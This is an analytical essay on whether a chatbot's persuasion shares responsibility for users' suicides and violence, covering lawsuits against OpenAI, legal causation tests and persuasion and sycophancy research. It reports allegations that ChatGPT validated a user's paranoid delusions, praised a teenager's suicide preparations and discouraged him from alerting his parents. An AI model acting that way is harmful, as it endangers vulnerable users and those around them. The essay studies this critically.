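# When an AI Model's Persuasion Shares Responsibility for a User's Harmful Act

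## The question and three cases that test it

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. Prosecutors had reviewed messages between ChatGPT and a man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." The Journal reported in *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* that he acknowledged at a press conference that ChatGPT is not a person, but said his office still had to look for criminal fault. He was unsure whether it would find OpenAI criminally at fault.

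According to Uthmeier, a human adviser who had said the same words would be put on trial, but nobody can put software on trial. Someone could agree about the human adviser and still deny that anything follows for a company whose program produced those words. But if a human adviser would have shared the guilt, who bears that share when the adviser is software? It might pass to the company or fall back on the user, or the comparison with a person might be a mistake. The same question comes up whenever someone does serious harm after a chatbot has argued for the act, praised it, agreed with the belief behind it or answered questions that made it easier.

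### Three cases from 2025

No trial has yet tested any of the three cases below, so it matters who vouches for each fact. Two of them involve suicide. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found many messages between him and the chatbot, and that August they sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). These facts are established, but the parents' account of what the messages amounted to is an allegation. The journalist Jess McHugh writes in *When The AI Says To Kill* (2026) that the replies at first urged Raine to seek support and later stopped doing so. According to the court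 filing, when he wrote that his brother was his best friend, ChatGPT replied that the brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his parents might notice it and stop him, ChatGPT advised him not to. The parents also allege that it supplied information about methods, approved of preparations he had shown it, and offered in admiring language to help him plan his death.

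The plaintiffs selected these quotations from a far longer record, but the quotations are damning if they are accurate and fairly chosen. The parents' complaint also compares the responses with a person's. According to the passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), "a trusted human may have responded with concern" and would have steered him to professional help. The Raines' standard is what a decent person would have done, which is more demanding than Uthmeier's standard of what a person would be punished for.

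On 17 April 2025, six days after Raine's death, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with murder and attempted murder. The court has since moved his trial to June 2027, according to Lentheus Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026), so his guilt is still only alleged. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that court filings list more than 200 AI messages as evidence. Uthmeier says that Ikner asked about weapons, ammunition and when he would encounter more people on campus, and that ChatGPT advised him.

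OpenAI says that in the same exchanges the chatbot gave "factual responses" containing information widely available online, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". A woman who is suing the company in federal court in Florida alleges that ChatGPT did encourage the shooting. Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing in part that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Both sides accept that the chatbot answered questions, but they disagree about whether it did anything more and how much answering is enough to make it share responsibility.

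Police found that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in early August 2025 at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Some of his conversations with ChatGPT are public because he posted several hours of video in which he scrolls through them. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes replies in those videos in which the chatbot assures him that he is not mentally ill, affirms that people are conspiring against him and tells him that he has a divine purpose. Adams's estate also alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother was watching him, portrayed delivery drivers, police officers and friends as agents working against him, and never suggested that he see a mental health professional.

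The public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing his mother or himself. The estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history, so nobody outside the company can tell whether such a conversation exists. OpenAI faces separate lawsuits on behalf of Soelberg's estate and the estate of Adams, the mother he killed. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the Soelberg lawsuit go ahead separately, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned in part that the risk that a user harms himself differs from the risk that he harms someone else, so a company might have known of one and not the other.

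### Encouragement, assistance and validation

Reporting on these cases tends to conflate encouragement, assistance and validation by a chatbot. Encouragement makes an act look right, brave or worth doing. Assistance is information or planning that makes the act easier to carry out. Validation is agreeing with a user's belief or plan instead of testing it. Roughly, encouragement affects what the user wants, assistance affects what he can do, and validation affects what he believes.

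The Florida State case, if OpenAI describes it correctly, involves only assistance. Thousands of harmless people could have received the same bare factual answers, such as a hunter asking about ammunition or a student asking when the union is busy. Whether such an answer counts as help with a crime depends on the rest of the conversation and what someone reading all of it would have gathered, so the 200-odd messages together matter more than any one of them.

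Soelberg's public chats come closest to pure validation. Nothing in them recommends violence. According to Collins and colleagues, ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. A man who is certain of these things may need no recommendation, because they already seem to him like a reason for violence. A speaker who confirms such beliefs without mentioning killing may still do more to cause the killing than someone who answers a question about equipment.

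Raine's parents allege both encouragement and assistance, and a single message can do both, as when a reply praises a preparation and offers to improve it. Validation can also turn into encouragement over time. McHugh describes a suit filed in June 2026 by the family of Christian Faith Madison. The suit alleges that after she told ChatGPT about a hospital stay and her worry that she was deluded, it fed her belief that she was a prophet, and that when she raised suicide, its replies recast it as a holy surrender. The labels therefore fit particular replies better than whole cases. They are still worth keeping apart because different defenses apply to them. That anyone could have looked up the information is a partial defense against a charge of assistance, but no defense against a charge of telling a frightened boy not to let his parents find out.

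### What it means to be responsible

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here. Suppose Ben asks Anna whether the ice on a pond will hold him. She says it will, he walks out, and the ice breaks. Anna has causal responsibility because her answer contributed to the accident, whether or not she did anything wrong. Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for what happened, and it depends on more than causation. Few people would blame Anna if she had measured the ice that morning and a warm spring underneath had since thinned it, but most would if she had said yes without looking because Ben plainly wanted to hear it. Liability means having to answer for the harm in law, by payment or punishment, and it can fall on someone else. If Anna was careless while working as a guide for a tour firm, the firm may have to pay Ben's hospital bill even if nobody blames its owner.

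Ben is responsible too, because he could see the ice. That counts for much more if he was an adult who knew about ponds than if he was nine. His responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce Anna's, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same accident.

People arguing publicly about the chatbot cases switch between these meanings, often within a sentence. Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Raine's parents and for Adams's estate, told McHugh that chatbots pushed people into "doing things that they would not have otherwise done", which is a claim about cause. Uthmeier's remark is about liability. OpenAI's reply to him, that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime", could mean that the answers made no difference to what happened, that a tool can't be blamed, or that the company isn't legally liable. Each of these claims would need its own evidence, and a person could believe any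 one of them without the others.

### User, model and company

Blame could fall on the user, the model or the company. The user is the one who acted, and if the act is a crime against someone else, he is legally the principal. In a suicide the user is also the one who died, and speaking of his blame at all may be both cruel and mistaken. The model is the software that produced the words. The company is the firm that trains, sells or runs the model. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, but Adams's estate is also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and twenty unnamed employees and investors.

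Uthmeier's hypothetical is about the model, but he is investigating people. "We are going to look at who knew what, designed what," he said, "or should have done what." His lawyers' theory rests on a Florida rule that treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal in it. In September 2026 he said he would push for new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, as WFSU reported in *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). His push for new laws suggests he may doubt that the existing rule is enough.

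How to divide blame between model and company depends partly on how a reply is produced. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that its developers first train on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of a text from everything before it. To reply, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment of the conversation is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. No employee writes the reply or reads it before the user does. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so the developers also have people rate or compare sample replies, and train the model to make the well-rated kind more likely. But people often rate a reply highly because it agrees with them, so too much of this training can give the model a habit of agreeing, which researchers call sycophancy. Memory can make the habit worse. Some chatbots store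 notes about a user and feed them into later conversations, so a delusion from March can shape an answer in June. Long conversations have a similar effect, because the model computes each new message from all the earlier ones, including its own. After forty messages that treat a conspiracy as real, another that does the same becomes the likely continuation.

The Raine and Soelberg cases concern GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in May 2024. Adams's estate alleges that the company built it to be "emotionally expressive and sycophantic" and instructed it not to challenge false premises. Seven suits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Collins and colleagues report that the company designed some of the changes to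 reduce sycophancy. But some users wanted the agreeable manner that the plaintiffs call a defect. They complained that the chatbot had lost its personality, and Altman promised to bring some of it back.

### The lawsuits so far

Raine's parents sued in August 2025. By the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge had coordinated thirteen similar California cases, including Raine's and one over the Soelberg killing, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). On 4 September 2026, Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that more than fifty suits had been filed over psychological harm, injury or death. Thirty-seven of them, thirty new suits by survivors and seven earlier ones, arose from the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February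 2026. Because one attack led to so many of the suits, the total is a poor measure of how often conversations with ChatGPT end in violence.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tim Bernard and Justin Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints, filed on 13 and 14 October. Four came from individuals who allege harms like those in the earlier suits. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and one is a proposed class action over children's data. Florida had filed its own civil suit in June. A family also sued Google in March 2026 over its Gemini chatbot's alleged role in a man's suicide, and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed in January to settle several cases.

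McHugh cites a public database that lists 19 deaths connected with AI use between the start of 2025 and the end of July 2026. The true number of deaths to which a chatbot contributed could be higher or lower, because "connected" is a loose word and a death can enter the list only if somebody notices a chat log. On 1 December 2026 the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, as KQED reported from San Francisco in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

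## How much a chatbot's words contribute to what a user does

When Jay Edelson says that chatbots pushed people into acts they would not otherwise have done, he is applying the but-for test, which is usually the first test of causation lawyers try. Under this test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying it to a chatbot means asking whether the same user would still have acted that night without the chatbot's words.

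### Would it have happened anyway?

"Without the words" can mean that the user had no chatbot, or had one that changed the subject, or had one that answered with concern and told him to call someone. Suppose a man would have killed himself if he had never opened the app, but would have phoned his sister if the chatbot had told him to. The chatbot's words made no difference compared with having no chatbot, but a decent reply would have saved his life. Raine's parents compare ChatGPT with a trusted human, and so with a decent reply, which is the fair comparison if the complaint is that a company built its model badly. Someone who claims that chatbots are driving up suicides has to compare them with a world that has no chatbots, and that comparison could give a different answer.

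In the Florida State case, the but-for test favors OpenAI, at least if ChatGPT's answers were as the company describes them. A man who can't get a fact from a chatbot will usually get it from a search engine. This argument is good but incomplete, because every extra step gives him time to reconsider.

The but-for test fails when two influences would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbors are poisoning him, and a chatbot and an online forum both tell him every day that he is right. He attacks the neighbors, and either influence alone would have led him to do it. Because he would still have attacked if only one of them had been missing, the test implies that neither caused the attack, which can't be right, since something plainly persuaded him.

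The but-for test also needs care when the words only hasten a harm. Lawyers ask whether the particular death would have happened when it did, because everyone dies eventually and otherwise no killer would be a but-for cause of death. If a depressed man would probably have attempted suicide within the year, and a chatbot's praise brought the attempt forward to tonight, then the praise is a but-for cause of tonight's attempt. The months he lost matter a great deal, since suicidal crises often pass and treatment takes time to work.

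The chatbot's contribution is harder to judge when the user had already made up his mind. Suppose he announces his plan, the chatbot praises it, and he carries it out as he would have done anyway. If he never took in the praise, it contributed nothing. But if he began to doubt the plan at midnight and the reply settled his doubt, then the reply did contribute to his act, even though he would have settled the doubt himself by morning.

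H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a fix in *Causation in the Law* (1959), which the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to a harm if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the harm. Suppose the man with the neighbors will attack once any two confidants agree with him, and his brother, a friend from the forum and a chatbot all do. He would still attack without the chatbot. But his delusion, his opportunity, his brother's agreement and the chatbot's agreement are together enough for an attack, and that set would not be enough without the chatbot's agreement. So the chatbot contributed, and by the same reasoning so did the brother and the friend.

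The NESS test also distinguishes between the two men who had already made up their minds. The man who ignored the applause had enough resolve to act without it, so adding the applause to the set changes nothing. For the man who had doubts at midnight, the reply was part of the set of conditions that kept him resolved through the night. Any reasoning he might have done later on his own can't replace the reply in that set, because it never happened.

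To use the test, we have to know which conditions were enough to produce the harm. We can work these out from physics for a house fire, but nobody can list them for a decision to kill. If earlier events don't fully determine human choices, there may be no such conditions. People arguing about persuasion therefore tend to ask instead whether the words made the act more likely, and by how much.

### From a raised risk to one person's case

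Some invented numbers show what follows from an answer. Suppose that among distressed users whom a chatbot does not encourage, 2 in 10,000 seriously harm themselves within a year. Among similar users whom it does encourage, 3 in 10,000 do. Of every three harms in the encouraged group, two would have happened anyway and one is due to the encouragement. If R₀ is the risk without encouragement and R₁ the risk with it, the share due to encouragement is

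(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3.

Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction among the exposed. Applied to a single person, it is called the probability of causation, which is the chance that the person's harm would not have occurred without the exposure.

In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not. Suppose the chatbot encourages a million such users and three hundred harm themselves, a hundred of them because of the encouragement. Each of the three hundred families can show only a one-in-three chance that the encouragement caused the harm, so on the statistics alone every family loses its case. The opposite unfairness appears if encouragement raises the risk from 2 to 5 in 10,000. Five hundred users then harm themselves, three hundred of them because of the encouragement. Every family can show a 60 percent chance, so every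 family wins, including the two hundred for whom the harm would have happened anyway.

The share, (R₁ − R₀)/R₁, is more than one half only when R₁ is more than twice R₀. If the risk exactly doubles, the chance is one half, which isn't quite "more likely than not". If it triples, the chance is two thirds. Some American judges have adopted this reasoning in suits over drugs and chemicals. In 1995, a federal appeals court asked whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

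The calculation assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the encouragement, but real users differ in other ways. People who bring up self-harm most often, in the longest conversations, give a sycophantic model the most opportunities to encourage them, and they were probably already in more danger. A raw comparison would therefore attribute part of that earlier danger to the chatbot.

It also assumes that encouragement never prevents a harm. Suppose that one of the two people who would have harmed themselves anyway finds the chatbot's enthusiasm so disturbing that she tells a friend and gets help. If the encouraged group still has three harms, only one would have happened anyway, so the encouragement caused the other two. The true share is then two thirds, although the risk rose only by half. Even with perfectly matched groups, one third is therefore a minimum. The calculation also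 underestimates the share when encouragement makes a harm happen sooner. A man who would have harmed himself in November and does it in March appears in the yearly figures as someone who would have done it anyway.

Finally, the calculation treats each person as an average member of the group. The table splits 100,000 encouraged users into two hypothetical types but keeps the overall risks the same as before.

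| | Users | Harms if not encouraged | Harms if encouraged | Share due to encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated users with delusions | 5,000 | 6 | 15 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 14 | 15 | 7% |
| All | 100,000 | 20 | 30 | 33% |

The families of isolated users with delusions all pass the threshold easily, while none of the other families comes close. A plaintiff's lawyer will want figures for people like her client, and the defense will want the average. Neither side has such figures for chatbots, because nobody has measured R₀ and R₁ for suicide or violence. The available evidence comes from experiments on milder acts and a growing number of clinical records.

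### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes it fairly clear that a chatbot can change what people do, not just what they say they think. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some people talked with the model Claude Opus 4.6, others with one of 18 professional fundraisers, and a control group had a chat that wasn't about politics or the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another chance to donate and detected no effect from either.

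In their three other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policy. AI models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Much of the advantage seems to come from the number of claims the models made, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had since been coached. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. The effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

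The fading of the effect is somewhat reassuring in politics, but much less so in a case of suicide, where the effect has to last only until the act and a user who comes back every night renews it.

To judge how much a chatbot influenced a user who had already made up his mind, it helps to know whether persuasion works on people who already lean toward an act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and an email address on a separate website. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions well but was the least effective way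 to get signatures. Getting people to plan when and how they would act was rather more effective. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

The defense that "he already wanted to" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Many people want to do something and don't, and conversation seems able to move some of them to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and has no downside for the signer, whereas someone who wants to die or to kill usually has strong reasons not to act. The petition study doesn't show how easily words overcome those reasons.

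Chatbots may persuade people far less in everyday use than in conversations devoted to persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against the user's view from the start moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation by 21.

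The covert effect was tiny partly because 40 percent of that group never saw the message. Even among those who did, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, and users whose conversations offered more openings to raise the subject were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

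This result matters to plaintiffs because it means that many hours with a chatbot are poor evidence of influence. Better evidence is how much of the conversation was about the act and how directly the chatbot argued for it. By the plaintiffs' accounts, though, their cases are very different from the covert condition. A lack of openings limited the chatbot's influence on most of the voters, but Soelberg repeatedly brought up the conspiracy he believed was against him, and the chatbot agreed with him at length.

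### Moral advice and flattery

A person can also come to do wrong because someone has told him that it isn't wrong. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which participants judged whether one may push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, either for or against pushing. The analysis included 1,269 people. Among those who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing, 70 percent approved of pushing, compared with 27 percent of those who read its argument against.

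The formula above gives (70 − 27) / 70, or about 61 percent. On the usual assumptions, about six in ten of those who approved of the push would not have approved if ChatGPT had given the opposite advice. This is well above the threshold, but Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many people ChatGPT moved from the view they would have reached alone.

Giving the recommendation without the argument made no detectable difference to how much the advice swayed readers, and neither did attributing the same text to a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that people in a dilemma accept any advice because it relieves them of the choice. If so, a bare "yes, do it" could influence a user as much as a careful argument. Later versions of ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and declined to take sides, so the result is more about readers than about current models.

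Such shifts may last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, under secret instructions to make strict raters more lenient and lenient raters stricter. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests they hadn't noticed its influence.

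The experiment is small, and the ratings might have moved toward the middle without the chatbot. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. The control ratings began near the middle, so they are a weak check on this explanation. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also found little consistent change in how severely people would punish the acts, so the softened judgments did not reliably carry over even to the closely related question of punishment.

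Validation is closer than any of this to what the lawsuits describe. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They used 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, choosing only posts where other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. When given statements describing deception, law-breaking and other harmful conduct, the models endorsed it 47 percent of the time.

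Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies were surer they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Their willingness was 28 and 21 percent lower in the two experiments with imagined quarrels and 10 percent lower in the one with real quarrels, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale after eight exchanges.

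In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the replies and found a possible mechanism. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Adams's estate alleges something similar but more severe about the conversations in which her son came to see her as an enemy.

These experiments compare flattery with honest disagreement, so some of the difference may come from honest replies making people humbler rather than from flattering ones making them more stubborn. This matters a good deal for the claim that people would be better off with no chatbot. It hardly matters for judging a company's design, since the company could have designed the chatbot to reply honestly.

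Knowing that a chatbot flatters doesn't seem to protect users much from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live conversation with 2,610 people, all of whom talked with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure of being right and no more willing to repair the quarrel. So a chatbot's flattery may still have influenced a user who knew about it.

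No participant in these experiments harmed themselves or anyone else, and testing whether a chatbot can talk people into doing so would be unethical. The results could overstate or understate a chatbot's influence on harmful acts. People resist persuasion more when the stakes are high, so a model that can get 21 pence from someone may fail completely to overcome their wish to live. But the participants were volunteers, most of whom spent minutes with a chatbot they hardly knew, while the lawsuits describe people in crisis who spent months with one that stored details from their earlier conversations. The experiments show that a chatbot's words do influence some people, but we can't use them to estimate the two risks in the formula.

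### Patients, surveys and news reports

Clinical records cover the relevant people and harms, but they have the opposite weakness. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They linked chatbot use to psychosis in 28 of these patients, or 0.013 percent. In 64 percent of the 28 cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and in 21 percent the patient had delusions about the chatbot. It had rarely set off new symptoms.

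The low percentage is a share of all mental health patients, many of whom may never have talked with a chatbot about their beliefs, so it doesn't measure the risk of doing so. It also depends on clinicians having asked about chatbots and recorded the answers. The findings do suggest that the chatbot seldom creates the illness. Serious harm is still possible, because a person can start to act on a delusion as it gets stronger.

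Another 28 Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it. About 8 of them (29 percent) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with about 17 of the 28 chatbot users (61 percent). Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at that stage are "hungry for answers" because they don't yet understand what is happening to them. The difference fits the idea of a vulnerable subgroup like the one in the table above, though both groups are small.

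Of the 28 cases linked to chatbot use, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers note that this coincided with that model's documented sycophancy. If the cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have come after the release. The model might explain the increase, but it might equally be that far more people were using chatbots, or that doctors had read about the problem and begun to ask about it.

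A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. PsyPost reported that the team found mentions for 126 patients and judged that 38 of them had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most commonly worsened delusions, in eleven patients. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in recorded cases over time to greater awareness among staff, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, but he suspects that most cases never reach the records. The team stresses that it has not shown a direct causal link between chatbot use and these consequences.

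There is little evidence on how much chatbots contribute to violence. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in one year and said that a chatbot had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. That proportion is hard to generalize from, because courts send psychiatrists the defendants whose minds are in question, and there is no count of equally deluded chatbot users who hurt nobody.

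Every collection of cases leaves out people who heard the same things from a chatbot and came to no harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* gathers 71 news articles and finds that they describe only 36 separate cases, most of them based on journalism rather than verified clinical data. These cases made the news because they ended badly. Without data on the people who were not harmed, we cannot estimate R₀ or R₁, and therefore cannot calculate the probability of causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

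Chatbots are now so widely used that many tragedies would involve one by coincidence. Suicide kills more than 720,000 people a year worldwide, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, and Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. At the world's average rate, about 79,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The real figure could easily be half or double that, because users differ from the world's population in age and country. By comparison, the 19 deaths in the public database are far too few to show whether chatbots raise the risk.

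A chatbot's contribution to psychosis is also hard to isolate. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The patient in that case report had a chatbot that confirmed his or her delusions and had also taken drugs that can cause them. A doctor can't tell just from the presence of both how the patient would have fared with only one.

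Surveys reach people who never see a doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0 percent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These numbers are alarming even if some respondents counted a clumsy reply as encouragement. But they measure exposure, and don't show what the teenagers did afterwards or whether those already thinking of self-harm had raised the subject themselves.

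Chatbots probably also help some people. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* cites a handful of studies in which AI tools designed for mental health improved symptoms and well-being. Clinicians designed those tools for patients, so the studies are weak evidence that a general chatbot like ChatGPT helps. A cold reply can also do harm. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* reports that three patients at a Nigerian clinic told their doctors that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. The audit covered only 28 patients, too few to estimate how common this is, but it suggests that a flat refusal is not always a safe baseline for judging the harm done by another reply.

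If chatbots help some users and harm others, national suicide figures could stay level even though some people die who would otherwise have lived. A company could correctly cite level figures as evidence about the average effect, but they would not show whether its chatbot contributed to a particular death. Proof that a chatbot led to one death also would not show that chatbots do more harm than good.

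Researchers could get better evidence by comparing equally distressed users just before and just after OpenAI switched from GPT-4o to a less agreeable model, to see whether fewer of the later users came to harm. The switch had nothing to do with how any individual user was feeling, and the study wouldn't require encouraging anyone to do anything. It would need both OpenAI's records of conversations and health authorities' records of outcomes.

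### What the conversation itself can reveal

A court hearing one family's case has the chat transcript, which the epidemiologist lacks. It may show that a user was wavering, that a reply answered his doubt, and that he quoted the reply back before acting. It may also show that he had bought what he needed and written his farewells before he mentioned the plan. Such evidence can help a case meet the "more likely than not" standard when the average risk alone would not, or defeat a case that would have met the standard on the average risk alone.

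The most telling allegation in the Raine complaint on this question concerns the exchange about Adam Raine leaving a sign where his parents might see it. Someone who hopes to be found is still undecided, and if the exchange took place as his parents say, ChatGPT argued against the one step that he thought might stop him. OpenAI can answer that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, but he could have been at risk for years and still have been open to rescue that week. It remains uncertain whether he would have left the sign if ChatGPT had approved, and whether his parents would have noticed it in time.

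Soelberg's case is hard to assess because a transcript is missing. The NESS test could count ChatGPT's agreement with his beliefs as a contribution even if other things influenced them too. Whether it did contribute depends largely on whether, in his last days, he was still asking the chatbot what to believe or no longer needed an answer. The chats that the estate says OpenAI has withheld might settle this.

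## When the user's own choice relieves those who persuaded

A user may be solely to blame for a harmful act even if a chatbot's words contributed to it. Unlike a push down the stairs, an argument works only if the person accepts it, and accepting it is something he does himself. A competent adult who hears an argument for doing something terrible can reject it, close the app or call someone he trusts, so the act is his own if he goes ahead with it.

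Defenders of this view can accept the findings of every experiment on persuasion, but they object to treating a persuaded adult as a victim of what he read. They argue that a woman who donates a kidney after reading an essay about donation deserves the credit for her choice, so a man who kills after reading an essay in favor of killing must be responsible for his. Otherwise, philosophers who defend a right to die and novelists who make revenge look noble would have to answer for every reader who acted on what they wrote.

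### Hart and Honoré's rule

Lawyers have made this idea a rule about causation. In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second intends to exploit the situation and isn't acting in concert with the first.

Their reasoning starts from how people explain events. When a warehouse burns down, nobody names oxygen as the cause. We trace the causes back only until we find something abnormal, and a deliberate human act ends the search more firmly than anything else. Once we learn that an arsonist lit the fire, we don't say that the shop caused it by selling him matches. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both principles, abnormality and choice.

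Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, put the rule more strongly in 1989. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a law article on his work, Williams treated a person's own will as the prime cause of what that person does when deciding who is responsible, so a later person who acts freely replaces an earlier one as the cause. He accepted that scientists can study the causes of human behavior and that judges may consider them in sentencing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted his view of responsibility in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man supplied a drug and the user injected it himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision.

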